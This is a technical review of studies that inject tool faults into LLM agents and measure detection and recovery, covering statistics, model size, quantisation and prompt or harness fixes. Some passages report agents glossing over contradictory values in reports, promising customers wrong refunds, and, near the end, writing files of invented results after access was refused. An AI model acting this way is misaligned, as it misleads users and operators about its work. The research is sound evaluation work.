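With different tasks in each condition and five runs per task, the same comparison would take about 170 tasks, or 850 runs, per condition. Adding tasks therefore helps more than repeating them, although a tester who also wants pass^k or a clean-run baseline still needs several runs of each task. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce the number of runs, because doing so changes the behaviour under test and can even increase the variation between tasks.

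The tester should average the repeats into one score per task and condition before computing an interval for paired tasks. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a comparison in which one configuration led another by 0.054 in a single run, with an advantage of 0.300 on one task. Averaged over the five tasks, that advantage accounts for the entire lead. Repeating all five tasks three times still gives five paired observations, not fifteen.

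Testing many faults also makes chance findings more likely. With nine independent comparisons and no real effects, the risk of at least one "significant" result at the 5 percent level is 37 percent. Holm's correction, which Kraishan uses, keeps this risk at or below 5 percent. The tester sorts the *p*-values and compares the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of comparisons, the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, until one is too large. Suppose five faults give 0.004, 0.018, 0.03, 0.2 and 0.6. The first passes because it is below 0.01. The second is above 0.0125, so the procedure stops there, although three of the five values are below 0.05. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, automates this correction, the intervals for grouped runs and the sample-size calculation.

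The correction for multiple comparisons works only if it covers every comparison the tester tried. In Kraishan's data, the drop in recovery from a renamed parameter was statistically significant only when the analysis adjusted for differences between models. Choosing between these analyses after seeing the results adds a comparison that the correction doesn't count, so the tester should write down the method and the list of comparisons before the first run.

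## What tests show about announced errors and silent wrong values

Sun, Min and colleagues (2024) point out in *Tools Fail* that most methods for tool use assume that correct inputs produce correct outputs and that errors come with a signal. In an early test of whether language models notice bad tool results, they gave models a calculator that returned wrong answers without an error message, and the models often accepted them. Models also often accepted wrong tool outputs when planning the actions of an embodied agent, such as a robot.

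Calculator errors are relatively easy to detect because a model can check arithmetic without the tool. If the calculator returns 931 for 23 × 17, a rough estimate of 20 × 20 = 400 exposes the error. A model has no similar way to detect that a keyboard price is 12 percent too low. Models that accept wrong calculator results will probably accept wrong prices from a shop's catalogue at least as often.

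Later studies adopted this idea of a silent error. *RITE*, for instance, bases its definition on it. But Sun and colleagues asked their models to accept or reject one output at a time. A controller working through a customer's request has to detect errors without being asked, while also keeping track of the task.

### Noticing faults in the middle of a task

Kraishan measured this on BFCL's multi-turn tasks. Of 400 candidates, 312 ran locally, had three to ten user messages and had an executable reference solution. Kraishan drew 24 of these at random, balanced across services such as the file system, the trading desk and travel booking. Six models attempted each task twice under each of five conditions: a timeout, a missing tool, a renamed parameter, a corrupted value, and no fault. This gave 1,440 runs. Two of the models were run another 480 times with an added instruction to check every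 result, bringing the total to 1,920. The instruction made no measurable difference.

The corruption kept the format of the result but changed a number by 20 to 60 percent, dropped an item from a list or replaced a field. These numerical errors are larger than the 10 to 25 percent shifts that Chen and colleagues use, so they should be easier to notice. Each fault occurred once, and the tools then worked normally. The system prompt told the controller to keep working towards the goal if a tool behaved unexpectedly, so the models had at least a hint that something might go wrong.

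| Condition | Runs analysed | Controller treated the result as a problem (%) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout | 379 | 91.6 | 88 to 95 |
| Missing tool | 273 | 91.2 | 87 to 95 |
| Renamed parameter | 284 | 91.2 | 86 to 95 |
| Corrupted value | 374 | 58.8 | 46 to 71 |
| No fault | 306 | 26.8 | 18 to 37 |

The three explicit faults call for quite different reactions, but their detection rates are within a percentage point of each other and average 91.3 percent. Kraishan concludes that controllers respond to the error message rather than to the content of the result. Timing doesn't explain the lower detection rate for corrupted values, because corrupted values and timeouts both occurred at a median of the second call.

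Correcting for false alarms widens the gap between explicit faults and corrupted values. If the controllers would have reported a problem in 26.8 percent of runs whatever the tool returned, then explicit faults triggered a reaction in about 88 percent of the remaining runs, and corrupted values in about 44 percent. This correction is rough because false alarms may be more common in some tasks than in others, but it suggests that controllers are about half as sensitive to a wrong value as to an error message.

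Some misses aren't the controller's mistake. A careful reader would have caught some of the corrupted results because they contradicted something the controller could see, such as a fuel level higher than the tank could hold, a list that had lost an item since the last call, or a stock symbol that belonged to a different company. Other wrong numbers may have been believable and impossible to catch, with nothing else in the conversation to compare them with. Kraishan doesn't separate these cases, so the 58.8 percent includes both. The wide interval shows that the rate also depends heavily on the task.

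Some of the misses are hard to excuse because the controller had the contradictory information but glossed over the discrepancy in its report, so the user would have no reason to check.

### Reasoning models changed their plans more and noticed less

The six models form three pairs. Each pair has a reasoning model, which works through a problem in extra text before it answers, and an ordinary model from the same family. Kraishan compared their runs on the same task with the same fault:

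| Family | Noticed: reasoning / ordinary (%) | Changed course: reasoning / ordinary (%) | Recovered: reasoning / ordinary (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 82.0 / 88.2 | 75.2 / 70.8 | 66.5 / 68.3 |
| DeepSeek (R1 / V3) | 78.6 / 82.5 | 74.6 / 65.9 | 38.9 / 42.1 |
| Qwen3 | 67.5 / 84.0 | 92.6 / 74.8 | 44.2 / 46.6 |

Across all 450 pairs of runs, the reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 points less often and changed their next action 10.4 points more often. Their recovery rate was 2.4 points lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

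Kraishan suggests that extra reasoning helps a model think of another course of action more than it helps it check a returned value. The way detection was measured may also explain the results. The judge reads what the controller wrote after the tool result, so a controller that notices an error but doesn't mention it counts as having missed it. If the judge saw only the visible messages, a reasoning model could have worked out the problem in its separate reasoning and then acted on it without comment. This would lower its detection rate and raise its rate of changing course, which matches the pattern in the table. Scoring the reasoning text as well would help settle the question.

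The pattern is also less general than the pooled figures suggest. Only the Qwen pair shows a clear difference on both measures. Claude's difference in noticing is no longer significant when the analysis uses all of its faulty runs instead of matched pairs. DeepSeek-R1 wrote tool calls as ordinary text in an average of 1.8 turns per run. The harness never ran those calls, so the model's results partly reflect a formatting problem. These findings don't justify choosing the reasoning version of a model on the assumption that it will be more careful with tool results.

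Noticing a fault also did surprisingly little for recovery. Controllers recovered in 55.6 percent of runs where they noticed the fault and 55.7 percent of runs where they didn't. These overall rates are misleading, because corrupted values are both the hardest fault to notice and one of the easier ones to recover from. Within a given type of fault, the odds of recovery were 1.5 times as high when the controller noticed. Part of that advantage came from differences between models, and when the analysis allowed for them, the ratio fell to 1.3 and was no longer statistically significant.

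The link is weak partly because Kraishan judges recovery by the end state. Repeating a wrong value to the user doesn't change that state, so a controller that misses the error can still count as having recovered. After a corrupted value, the end state matched that of a clean run in 60.4 percent of cases, about as often as after a timeout.

### Silent faults that one more call would fix

Zhu and colleagues made it easier to control how noticeable a wrong value is and how much it matters. In ToolMaze, the false outputs must be detectable by common sense. The model that writes them must also change the fields that later tools use, so a controller that accepts a false output passes the error on to its next step.

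The prompt warned the nine tested models that tools might fail or return unexpected data. The models recovered from the following shares of the faults they encountered, averaged over the four levels of task complexity.

| | Transient (%) | Persistent (%) |
|---|---|---|
| **Explicit** | 81.4 | 38.1 |
| **Silent** | 27.7 | 17.6 |

On average, recovery was 37 points lower when the fault was silent. Without the warning, it was lower for both kinds of fault.

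The transient column gives the fairest comparison because a single repeated call fixes the fault in both rows. Models that recover from explicit faults can evidently call a tool again, but they mostly don't after silent ones, which suggests that they haven't detected the problem. The difference between explicit and silent faults is smaller when the faults are persistent, but only because the recovery rate for explicit ones is already so low.

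Tasks with a single chain of calls show the difference most sharply, because no substitute tool can supply the right value. Here are three of the models on these C1 tasks:

| Model | Recovery, explicit transient (%) | Recovery, silent transient (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B (27 billion parameters) | 92.0 | 7.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (size undisclosed) | 92.6 | 8.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (size undisclosed) | 96.8 | 52.2 |

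The three models are almost equally good at repeating a call that failed openly, so a test with only explicit transient faults would have shown almost no difference in recovery between them on these tasks. Gemini's much higher rate in the last column shows that the silent faults could be caught.

Having a substitute tool helped a lot. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recovered from 52.1 percent of the silent transient faults in C2 tasks, where a second tool or short sequence can do the same job. Having another source may have led the model to compare results. But taking another path also counts as recovery, so a model that routinely called both tools could be counted as recovering without detecting the fault. Zhu and colleagues don't distinguish between these two explanations.

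None of the nine models is small. The two smallest, Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, recovered from 16.6 and 12.7 percent of silent transient faults across all four levels. Some larger models did no better, including MiniMax-M2.7 at 9.9 percent.

### Right answers without an admitted error

*When Tool Outputs Go Wrong*, a study of belief revision from ICML 2026, seems to contradict these results. The experimenters took successful runs on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. In each run, they replaced one tool result that the answer depended on, then let the model continue with unaltered tool outputs. They did this 3,175 times, with three models and six kinds of altered result. The model still reached the right answer in 87.5 percent of the runs they judged.

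In 54.8 percent of judged runs, the model's final answer was right even though it never acknowledged that the earlier evidence was wrong. Suppose the question is which of two composers was born first, and a corrupted search result gives the wrong birth year for one of them. If a later page gives the right year, the model can use that year and answer correctly without working out which page was wrong, or even detecting that they disagree.

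In ToolMaze, such a run would usually fail. The tools there also return correct values after a silent transient fault, but the false value stays uncorrected unless the controller calls the same tool again or calls a substitute. A HotpotQA run, by contrast, can recover through evidence that the model was going to read anyway. Subtracting the unacknowledged successes from the 87.5 percent leaves 32.7 percent of runs in which the model both acknowledged the error and answered correctly. This is much closer to ToolMaze's 27.7 percent, although the two figures measure different things.

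Two other differences make the HotpotQA test easier. Its runs had all succeeded before the experimenters altered them, whereas the ToolMaze models completed 42 to 77 percent of their tasks with working tools. A model may also remember a Wikipedia fact from training, but it can't remember the output of a simulated booking service, and ToolMaze's prompt forbids replacing a tool result with the model's own knowledge.

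On HotpotQA, GPT-4.1, whose size OpenAI has not disclosed, recovered in 94 to 98 percent of cases, depending on the condition, compared with 71 to 78 percent for Llama 3.3, which has 70 billion parameters. As in the other studies, the models often noticed missing or obviously irrelevant evidence but usually failed to notice wrong evidence that read fluently.

The 87.5 percent is more or less reassuring depending on what the controller does between receiving the false result and the true one. If a question-answering system answers only at the end, a silent correction is good enough for the user, though the operator never learns that a tool is broken. In the keyboard shop, the contradictory figure arrives after the exchange has gone through, too late for a correction to undo the broken promise.

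### When silent faults look milder than explicit ones

Chen and colleagues' results point in the opposite direction to most of the above, with explicit faults lowering the pass rate more than silent ones. They tested Qwen3-4B-Thinking, which has 4 billion parameters, on retail tasks without special help. It passed 64.3 percent of tasks when all tools worked. With explicit faults, it passed between 6.2 percent (server errors) and 15.2 percent (rate limits), with timeouts at 12.4 percent. With silent faults, it passed 20.6 percent (partial data), 28.9 percent (stale values) and 33.8 percent (factual errors).

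The studies disagree less about how controllers behave than about what they count:

| Study | What counts | Explicit (%) | Silent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kraishan | The controller treats the result as a problem | 91.3 | 58.8 |
| Kraishan | The end state matches a clean run | 59.6 (timeouts) | 60.4 |
| Zhu and colleagues | The controller retries, switches or correctly stops | 59.8 | 22.6 |
| Chen and colleagues | The controller completes the task | 12.4 (timeouts) | 33.8 (factual errors) |

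In the tests of Chen and colleagues, only the explicit faults stop a call from running. Suppose a customer wants to cancel an order worth $120 and asks how much money will come back. Here is what could happen under each fault:

| | Timeout on the cancellation | Wrong total in the order lookup |
|---|---|---|
| What the controller reads | "Error: request timed out after 30s" | A total of $138 |
| What it does next | Gives up and says that the order still stands | Cancels the order and promises $138 |
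| The order at the end | Still pending | Cancelled, with a refund of $120 |
| What the customer believes | The truth | A refund $18 too high |
| Score by end state | Fail | Pass |

The controller that answered truthfully fails, which is partly fair because it should have tried again and the customer still has an unwanted order. The controller that misled the customer passes, which is too generous, as it was in the wrong-price run.

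This explanation also fits the order of the three silent faults. Partial data can remove something the controller needs for the next call, such as a payment method, so it blocks progress almost like an error message. A stale status can make the controller choose the wrong action, such as trying to cancel an order that has already arrived. A price that is 15 percent too high often affects no call, because the exchange and cancellation tools don't take prices as arguments. AgentNoiseBench reports the same order for failed calls, incomplete responses and wrong values in its retail results, which come from much larger models.

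*Outcome Monitors* (2026) gives more direct evidence that completion scores miss wrong values. It injects faults copied from production incidents and follows the corrupted values through each run. The values spread to later steps in roughly one in five of the runs where it could trace them, and about two thirds of the runs with such spread still passed.

But the scoring rule may not account for the whole difference. A run in the tests of Chen and colleagues can contain up to five faults, and they don't explain how they classify a run with both a timeout and a wrong price. The pass rate for factual errors is 33.8 percent, well above the model's overall pass rate of about 20 percent under the same conditions. One possible reason is that a controller that gives up after an early timeout never reaches the later lookups where a wrong price could appear, so the runs with factual errors tend to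 be those that got past the explicit faults. The average run fell from 11.9 steps to 10.3 when the faults were on, which is consistent with giving up early.

The 12.4 percent pass rate on timeouts shows a real weakness, since most of these timeouts would have gone away if the controller had kept trying. The 33.8 percent pass rate on wrong numbers doesn't show that the model noticed them or handled them well, because Chen and colleagues didn't measure detection. Theirs is the only one of these studies known to include small models, so there is still no good estimate of how often a small controller notices a silent fault mid-task.

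Outcome scores sometimes do reveal the harm from silent faults. In ToolMaze, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 75.5 percent of tasks with an explicit transient fault and 27.8 percent with a silent one, because later steps depended on the altered fields. A tester can reproduce this effect in the keyboard shop by corrupting a value that the controller has to act on, such as an item number or whether a model is in stock. A controller that trusts the result will then order the wrong keyboard or refuse a valid exchange, and the database will show the error. For values that the controller only passes on to the customer, the grader has to compare the figures in the controller's messages with the true ones.

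## How much model size matters

The 4-billion-parameter controller that Chen and colleagues tested failed most retail tasks once its tools became unreliable. Much larger models also perform much worse with faulty tools, so this result alone doesn't show that the controller failed because it was small.

### Seven models on ten sets of tasks

Chen and colleagues tested seven models on the same kinds of fault. Four belong to Alibaba's Qwen3 family and have 4, 8, 32 and 235 billion parameters. The other three are large models from other companies. They used ten task sets: the three domains of τ²-bench, the BFCL multi-turn tasks, and six extended sets of retail and airline tasks, some with customers who are unclear or change their minds.

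Pass rates fell in 69 of the 70 combinations of model and task set. The exception was the 8-billion-parameter model on the τ²-bench airline tasks, where it gained six percentage points, or three tasks out of 50. The biggest loss was 46.7 points, for the 4-billion-parameter model on one of the extended retail sets.

The share kept in the table is the pass rate with faults divided by the pass rate without them. The last column uses the same calculation, but with pass rates averaged over all ten sets.

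| Model | Retail, clean (%) | Retail, faults (%) | Share kept, retail (%) | Share kept, BFCL (%) | Share kept, all ten (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 56.1 | 15.8 | 28 | 43 | 47 |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.2 | 17.5 | 42 | 56 | 69 |
| Qwen3-32B | 43.0 | 21.1 | 49 | 48 | 68 |
| Qwen3-235B | 57.9 | 42.1 | 73 | 44 | 74 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 57.0 | 37.7 | 66 | 58 | 74 |
| GLM-4.7 | 60.5 | 29.8 | 49 | 50 | 65 |
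| MiniMax-M2.5 | 64.9 | 56.1 | 86 | 67 | 80 |

On τ²-bench retail, the smallest Qwen model (4 billion parameters) and the largest (235 billion) pass almost the same number of tasks without faults, but with faults the larger one passes more than twice as many. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance. With 114 tasks per pass rate, and treating the clean and faulty runs as independent, the 95 percent interval for the share of its clean pass rate that each model keeps under faults is about 18 to 44 percent for the smaller model and 56 to 95 percent for the larger one.

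Losses in percentage points would be misleading for weak models, which have few points to lose. On telecom, the 4-billion-parameter model lost only 1.8 points, falling from 21.1 to 19.3 percent of tasks passed. GLM-4.7 lost 21.1 points but still passed 68.4 percent with faults.

The share of the clean score that a model keeps avoids this problem but is very imprecise when the clean score is low. The 4-billion-parameter model passed 24 telecom tasks with clean tool outputs and 22 with faulty ones, a share of 92 percent with an interval of roughly 55 to 154 percent. A tester should therefore report both pass rates next to the share.

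Chen and colleagues advise against reading the Qwen rows as a size trend. The 4-billion-parameter model is a reasoning version, and the 8-billion model is not. Over all ten sets, the share kept rises most between these two models, from 47 to 69 percent. The next model is four times as large but keeps the same share. The gap between the 4-billion and 8-billion models also appears on the 402 held-out retail tasks, where they kept 31 and 57 percent of their clean scores. Reasoning may not be the cause either, since Kraishan's reasoning and ordinary Qwen3 models recovered about equally often.

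The largest Qwen model's advantage also disappears on BFCL, where it lost 33.5 points and kept almost the same share of its clean score as the 4-billion-parameter model. A company that chose the larger model for its resilience in retail might not see the same advantage with different tools.

### ToolMaze's line through six large models

Zhu and colleagues claim that fault tolerance improves 3.66 times more slowly with model size than ordinary task completion does. For ToolMaze's six open models, they plotted task success with working tools and recovery rate against the number of parameters on a logarithmic scale, and fitted a straight line to each. A tenfold increase in size went with a gain of 17.85 points in task success, but only 4.88 points in recovery rate.

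The smallest of the six models has 27 billion parameters, so the fitted lines are no evidence about small models, and they are weak evidence even about large ones. With working tools, Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3.5-397B-A17B both completed between 42 and 45 percent of the tasks, although the fitted line predicts a lead of about 21 points for the larger one. The slope depends heavily on GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which completed 68 to 76 percent and differ from the Qwen models in much more than size.

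The fit also uses total parameters. Qwen3.5-397B-A17B uses only 17 billion of its parameters for each token, while Qwen3.6-27B uses all 27 billion. Counting only the parameters used for each token would make Qwen3.6-27B the larger of the two.

Even with better data, the ratio of 3.66 would be hard to interpret, because the same improvement changes the two scores by different amounts. Suppose a larger model gets each step right 95 percent of the time instead of 90. On a task that needs seven correct steps in a row, its success rate rises from 48 to 70 percent. If recovery depends on getting one step right, such as repeating a call, the recovery rate rises by only 5 points. Task success would then appear to grow more than four times as fast as recovery, although the model had improved equally on every step.

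Chen and colleagues found the opposite pattern in their retail results. Their smallest and largest Qwen models performed about equally well with working tools but very differently with faulty ones.

Tian and colleagues also conclude that size alone doesn't make a model robust, noting that large closed models had no clear advantage over open ones in ToolBench-X. GPT-5.4, for example, solved 45.3 percent of the tasks, only five points more than Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct. But OpenAI hasn't published GPT-5.4's size, so this comparison isn't a test of size. Wang, Hager and colleagues made a more relevant comparison, within the Llama and Qwen families, and also found that resilience didn't improve with size.

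### Mistakes the model makes itself

*MENTOR* (Choi, Song and colleagues, 2025), which introduces a method for training small models to use tools, examined errors that models made on their own rather than injected ones. It compared runs in which a model made an invalid call with runs in which it didn't. The small model's accuracy was 73.2 percent without an invalid call and 43.4 percent with one. The accuracy of its teacher, a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, was only 0.5 points lower with an invalid call. The small model's rate of invalid calls was 31.6 percent, compared with 1.7 percent for the teacher.

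Choi and colleagues don't name the small model in this analysis. It is probably Qwen3-8B (8 billion parameters), which they use for their other comparisons with the teacher.

They conclude that the small model can't correct itself after an error. This may be true, but harder problems probably cause both more invalid calls and more wrong answers, and that alone could produce a gap of this size. Suppose half the problems are easy and half are hard, and the model solves 90 percent of the easy ones and 30 percent of the hard ones. Suppose also that it makes an invalid call on 10 percent of the easy problems and 50 percent of the hard ones, and that these calls never affect whether it solves the problem. Its accuracy would still be 69 percent in runs without an invalid call and 40 percent in runs with one.

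The teacher's result doesn't rule this out. The teacher makes so few invalid calls that there are few runs from which to estimate their effect, and few of the problems may be difficult for it.

*The Tool Decathlon* makes the same split and finds that most models do worse in runs with tool errors, so the same objection applies. Injected faults avoid this objection because the tester chooses where the errors occur, so their placement doesn't depend on the problem's difficulty. With natural errors, a tester could at least compare several runs of the same problem.

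Choi and colleagues also describe a run in which Qwen3-8B gives a wrong answer even though the tools work correctly. The problem defines *g*(*x*) as the square root of *x* and *t*(*x*) as 3 − *g*(*x*), and asks for *t*(*g*(16)). The model takes two square roots, subtracts 2 from 3 and gets the right answer, 1. While checking its work, it swaps the numbers in the subtraction and gets −1, then drops a sign in an addition and gets 5. It submits 5 because that was the latest result.

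This matters for silent faults, because a second call helps only if the controller makes it correctly and can decide which of two conflicting results to trust. One example can't show how often small models fail at this, but a test could measure it by counting the clean runs in which a check replaces a correct value with a wrong one.

### Models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters

*AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) used 199 single-turn tasks to test 21 models, from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters plus OpenAI's o4-mini, whose size is undisclosed. Several of the models have fewer than 4 billion parameters. Of the 22 disturbances, 16 change the user's request or the tool descriptions, and six affect tool results. In those six, the first call always returns an explicit fault, such as a timeout, an authorisation error or a message that a parameter is no longer valid. The grader then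 checks whether the model's next turn contains the correct call.

The table shows general-purpose models, with the results for the six faults averaged.

| Model | Clean (%) | After a failed first call (%) | Share kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 57.3 | 36.8 | 64 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 60.8 | 37.1 | 61 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 51.8 | 34.4 | 66 |
| Qwen3-8B | 67.3 | 38.0 | 56 |
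| Qwen3-14B | 74.9 | 49.9 | 67 |
| Qwen3-32B | 75.4 | 37.7 | 50 |
| o4-mini | 70.9 | 43.3 | 61 |

The number in each open model's name gives its size in billions of parameters. The three smallest models kept about as much of their clean score as o4-mini did. The losses have a margin of error of about 7 points, so most of the differences in the last column could be noise. Still, if a model with 1.5 billion parameters were much worse at retrying than one with 32 billion, the gap should be visible here.

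However, the test is narrow. It measures what a model does immediately after one error message, with no long conversation to track and no wrong values to detect. It also rewards blindly repeating the original call, even when the tool reports that a parameter is no longer valid and a sensible model would change its arguments.

Zhou and colleagues classified 808 failed responses from a 3-billion-parameter model trained for tool use. In 53 percent of them, the model made a wrong call, typically to the same tool with slightly different arguments. In the other 47 percent, it made no call and often told the user to try again later. The model clearly gave up when it made no call, but some of the wrong calls may have been reasonable reactions to a misleading message. This may noticeably affect the scores.

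Training for function calling raised the clean scores of the small models but didn't make them better at handling errors. ToolRL, one such method, uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries responses and gets rewards for correct calls. Each cell below gives the clean score, followed by the score after a failed first call.

| Starting model | Before ToolRL (%) | After ToolRL (%) |
|---|---|---|
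| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 57.3 / 36.8 | 70.4 / 32.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 60.8 / 37.1 | 63.8 / 32.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 51.8 / 34.4 | 62.8 / 33.2 |

The declines in the second figure are small enough to be noise, but all three are in the same direction. A tester who saw only the clean scores would think the specialised 1.5-billion-parameter model was clearly better than the general one.

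Supervised training, in which a model learns to copy example calls, did far worse. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained on clean examples scored 59.8 percent with working tools and only 2.1 percent after a failed first call. This supports the concern about Sharma and Mehta's advice to fine-tune small models on records of successful interactions. In these results, training method mattered much more than parameter count.

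The smallest models often fail before a tool returns anything. *Beyond Fluent Generation* (2026) tests whether models below 2 billion parameters can write a correct call. Of 658 failures, 588 contained no JSON that the software could recover. About 200 of the failures came from Pythia-1.4B, which almost never produced a usable call. Qwen2.5-1.5B had perfect scores on calculations, task creation and email, but it also failed all 20 weather requests with malformed calls under greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token. It passed 70 percent of the weather requests when it chose tokens with some randomness.

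A fault test on a small model should count malformed retries separately, or use constrained decoding to prevent them. Otherwise, a model that correctly retries a call but misplaces a bracket looks the same in the results as one that didn't retry. There seems to be no published test of silent faults on models below 4 billion parameters.

### Compressed models

Small models are often quantised, which means storing each parameter with fewer bits to save memory. Hu (2026), in *Quantization Effects on Tool-Failure Recovery Vary Across Prompts and Evaluation Designs*, tested whether this affects recovery from tool failures. Hu compared 8-bit and 4-bit versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B (8 and 7 billion parameters) on 20 order-management tasks, using five system prompts. Each required tool call was tested in turn by making it fail once, then work if the model repeated it.

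Neither the 4-bit nor the 8-bit versions were consistently better. On tasks that both versions could complete without faults, the 8-bit Llama's recovery rate was 0 to 20 points higher than the 4-bit one's, depending on the prompt. The 8-bit Qwen's rate was 50 points lower than the 4-bit one's with one prompt and 35 points higher with another. Both Qwen comparisons used the same ten tasks, so task differences can't explain the reversal.

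Llama with the fifth prompt shows how much the result can also depend on the scoring:

| What the score covers | Lead of the 8-bit version (points) |
|---|---|
| Tasks that each version passed without faults | −17.5 |
| The nine tasks that both passed without faults | 0 |
| All 20 tasks, with a clean failure counted as zero | +28.3 |
| All 20 tasks, with strict rules on format | −15.0 |

When the tool outputs had no faults, the 8-bit version passed 19 tasks and the 4-bit version only 10. On the nine tasks that both passed, both recovered from faults every time. The 8-bit version looks worse in the first row only because it also had to recover on ten harder tasks, which the 4-bit version had not passed even without faults.

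The result reverses again in the last row because the 8-bit version often submitted an expression such as "200.0 * 0.5" instead of the amount. Hu's normal scoring evaluates the expression, while the strict scoring rejects it. The right choice depends on what the software receiving the answer accepts.

Hu also ran Llama at 3 bits. With one prompt it recovered in none of 32 attempts, and with another in 17 of 21. Hu treats this result as exploratory, and the two prompts led to different sets of tasks, but it is a good reason to retest recovery after compressing a model. The problem may not show up in scores from tests without faults. In *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (2026), a study of tool use in Polish without injected faults, a 7-billion-parameter model scored about the same at every precision from 8 bits down to 3.

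*Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026) explains how a final score can hide such damage. It compares 4-bit controllers with their 16-bit originals and finds that calls to nonexistent tools became about 2.5 times as frequent in models that already made them. The final scores barely changed because the controllers usually corrected themselves after reading the error messages. Those corrections depend on accurate error messages and enough remaining turns. Injected faults can take away both, so a compressed model might lose more under faults than its clean score suggests. The study didn't inject faults, so this remains to be tested.

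Hu's first row also shows a risk in comparing small and large models. If a tester injects faults only into the tasks each model passes without faults, the weaker model gets an easier test. Comparing recovery on the tasks both models pass avoids this, although the shared set may be small and easy. The pass rate over all tasks shows how much work each model would complete.

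## Helping a controller recover without retraining it

A developer who can't retrain a controller can still change the system prompt, change the text of failed tool results, or have the harness add notes. These measures differ mainly in how much information they give the controller, from a general warning that tools can fail to a list of tools to use instead. The harness can also fix some faults before they reach the controller.

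### Warnings in the prompt

Zhu and colleagues ran ToolMaze with and without a prompt that warns about faults. The warning, which *Outcome Monitors* reprints, permits the model to stop and lists what to check in each result: whether the fields are present, the values are reasonable and the types are right for the next step.

Each cell gives the task success rate without the warning, then with it.

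| Model | Working tools (%) | Explicit persistent fault (%) | Silent transient fault (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 56.5 / 55.5 | 22.8 / 25.3 | 9.5 / 9.3 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 41.5 / 38.0 | 16.5 / 18.3 | 6.3 / 7.5 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 42.3 / 44.5 | 15.5 / 27.8 | 4.8 / 11.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.0 / 76.3 | 27.0 / 39.5 | 5.8 / 27.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.3 / 68.8 | 30.0 / 42.5 | 6.8 / 43.3 |

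Zhu and colleagues' combined score for ranking models rose by 20.8 points for Gemini but by only 1.0 for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. Permission to stop explains some of the gain on persistent faults but none of the gain on silent transient faults, because stopping never earns credit on those tasks. When the tools worked, the warning lowered average success across all nine models only slightly, from 60.7 to 60.2 percent.

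Several differences could explain why Kraishan's added instruction to check each result had no such effect. The standard prompt already mentioned that a tool might behave unexpectedly, so the extra line added less. Only the two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 received it, and they already noticed more than 80 percent of the faults. ToolMaze's false values have to be detectable by common sense, so a list of things to check can help a model catch them, whereas some of Kraishan's altered numbers may have looked ordinary.

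Nobody has tested the parts of the ToolMaze prompt separately. A short disclaimer improved detection in Sun and colleagues' early calculator experiments, so the length of a warning is probably not what matters most. Naming concrete checks seems more likely to help than asking for general care. Small models remain untested here, and two of the weaker models in the table hardly benefited.

### The same error in a different place

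A controller normally receives an error in a *tool message*, the part of the conversation where the harness puts tool results. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) tested whether putting the same error elsewhere changes the controller's next action.

Their first study tested six open models with 7 to 35 billion parameters on 60 invented scenarios with three kinds of error. The model should repeat the call after a temporary error, correct the argument named in the message after a fixable one, and stop and tell the user after an unrecoverable one. When the tool message contained a temporary error, five of the models repeated the call in at most 37 percent of cases, and one never did.

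Woo and colleagues then deleted the failed call and described it in the user's message, as a note from the software that runs the tools. With this change, the same five models almost always responded correctly to temporary and fixable errors. Five of the six models also did better when the researchers left the error in the tool message and added one sentence of guidance, saying, for example, that a retry should succeed.

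Deleting the failed call had a serious side effect. Llama-3.1-8B (8 billion parameters) kept calling tools after unrecoverable errors. Even when the note ended with "Do not call any tool again", it stopped in none of 60 cases. When the note came in a new user message after the failed call, it stopped in 59 of 60. A second study, which brought the total to 13 models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, found the same problem in Llama-3.3-70B:

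| How Llama-3.3-70B learned of an unrecoverable error | Stopped correctly (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary tool message | 95 |
| Failed call deleted, note in the earlier user message | 2 |
| Failed call kept, note in a new user message after it | 100 |

For the other models, the two kinds of note differed by no more than 0.2 points on average. Keeping the failed call and adding a new message is therefore the safer default, though Qwen2.5-7B did slightly worse with it. On failures inserted into six real coding sessions, this approach raised Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's share of correct next actions from about 21 to 56 percent.

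Woo and colleagues also cite a study of models with 0.135 to 1.7 billion parameters, in which a record of the failed call raised the probability of repeating it from 6 to 54 percent. A software-written description of the failure removed about three quarters of that effect. So for very small models, useless repetition may be a bigger problem than giving up.

To test whether better placement helps models finish whole tasks, Woo and colleagues built a layer into an *inference engine*, the software that runs the model. The layer recognises errors by their wording, sorts them into the three kinds and adds the note with guidance. On ToolMaze's explicit faults, it raised the pass rate by 14.2 points for models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for models of 32 to 70 billion. Qwen3-8B's pass rate on transient faults rose from 3 to 43 percent. The layer had no measurable effect on Kraishan's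 tasks.

The layer's rules gave the right guidance for 29.8 percent of ToolMaze's error messages, the wrong guidance for 3.9 percent, and none for the rest, which didn't match any rule. With the smaller models, a client program that had access to the type of each injected fault scored 16.8 points higher than the layer. The harness often has this information too, such as whether a request timed out or the service refused it. It should pass this to the controller so that another program doesn't have to guess from the wording of the error.

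In a small test, guidance kept a coding agent from inventing results when a service refused access. The agent had to fetch data from the service and write the result to a file. Without the layer, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B reported the problem in 7 of 12 runs and wrote a file of invented results in 5. With the layer, they reported it in all 12 and invented nothing. When the failure was temporary, however, Qwen3-8B passed 2 of 6 runs with the layer and 3 without it.

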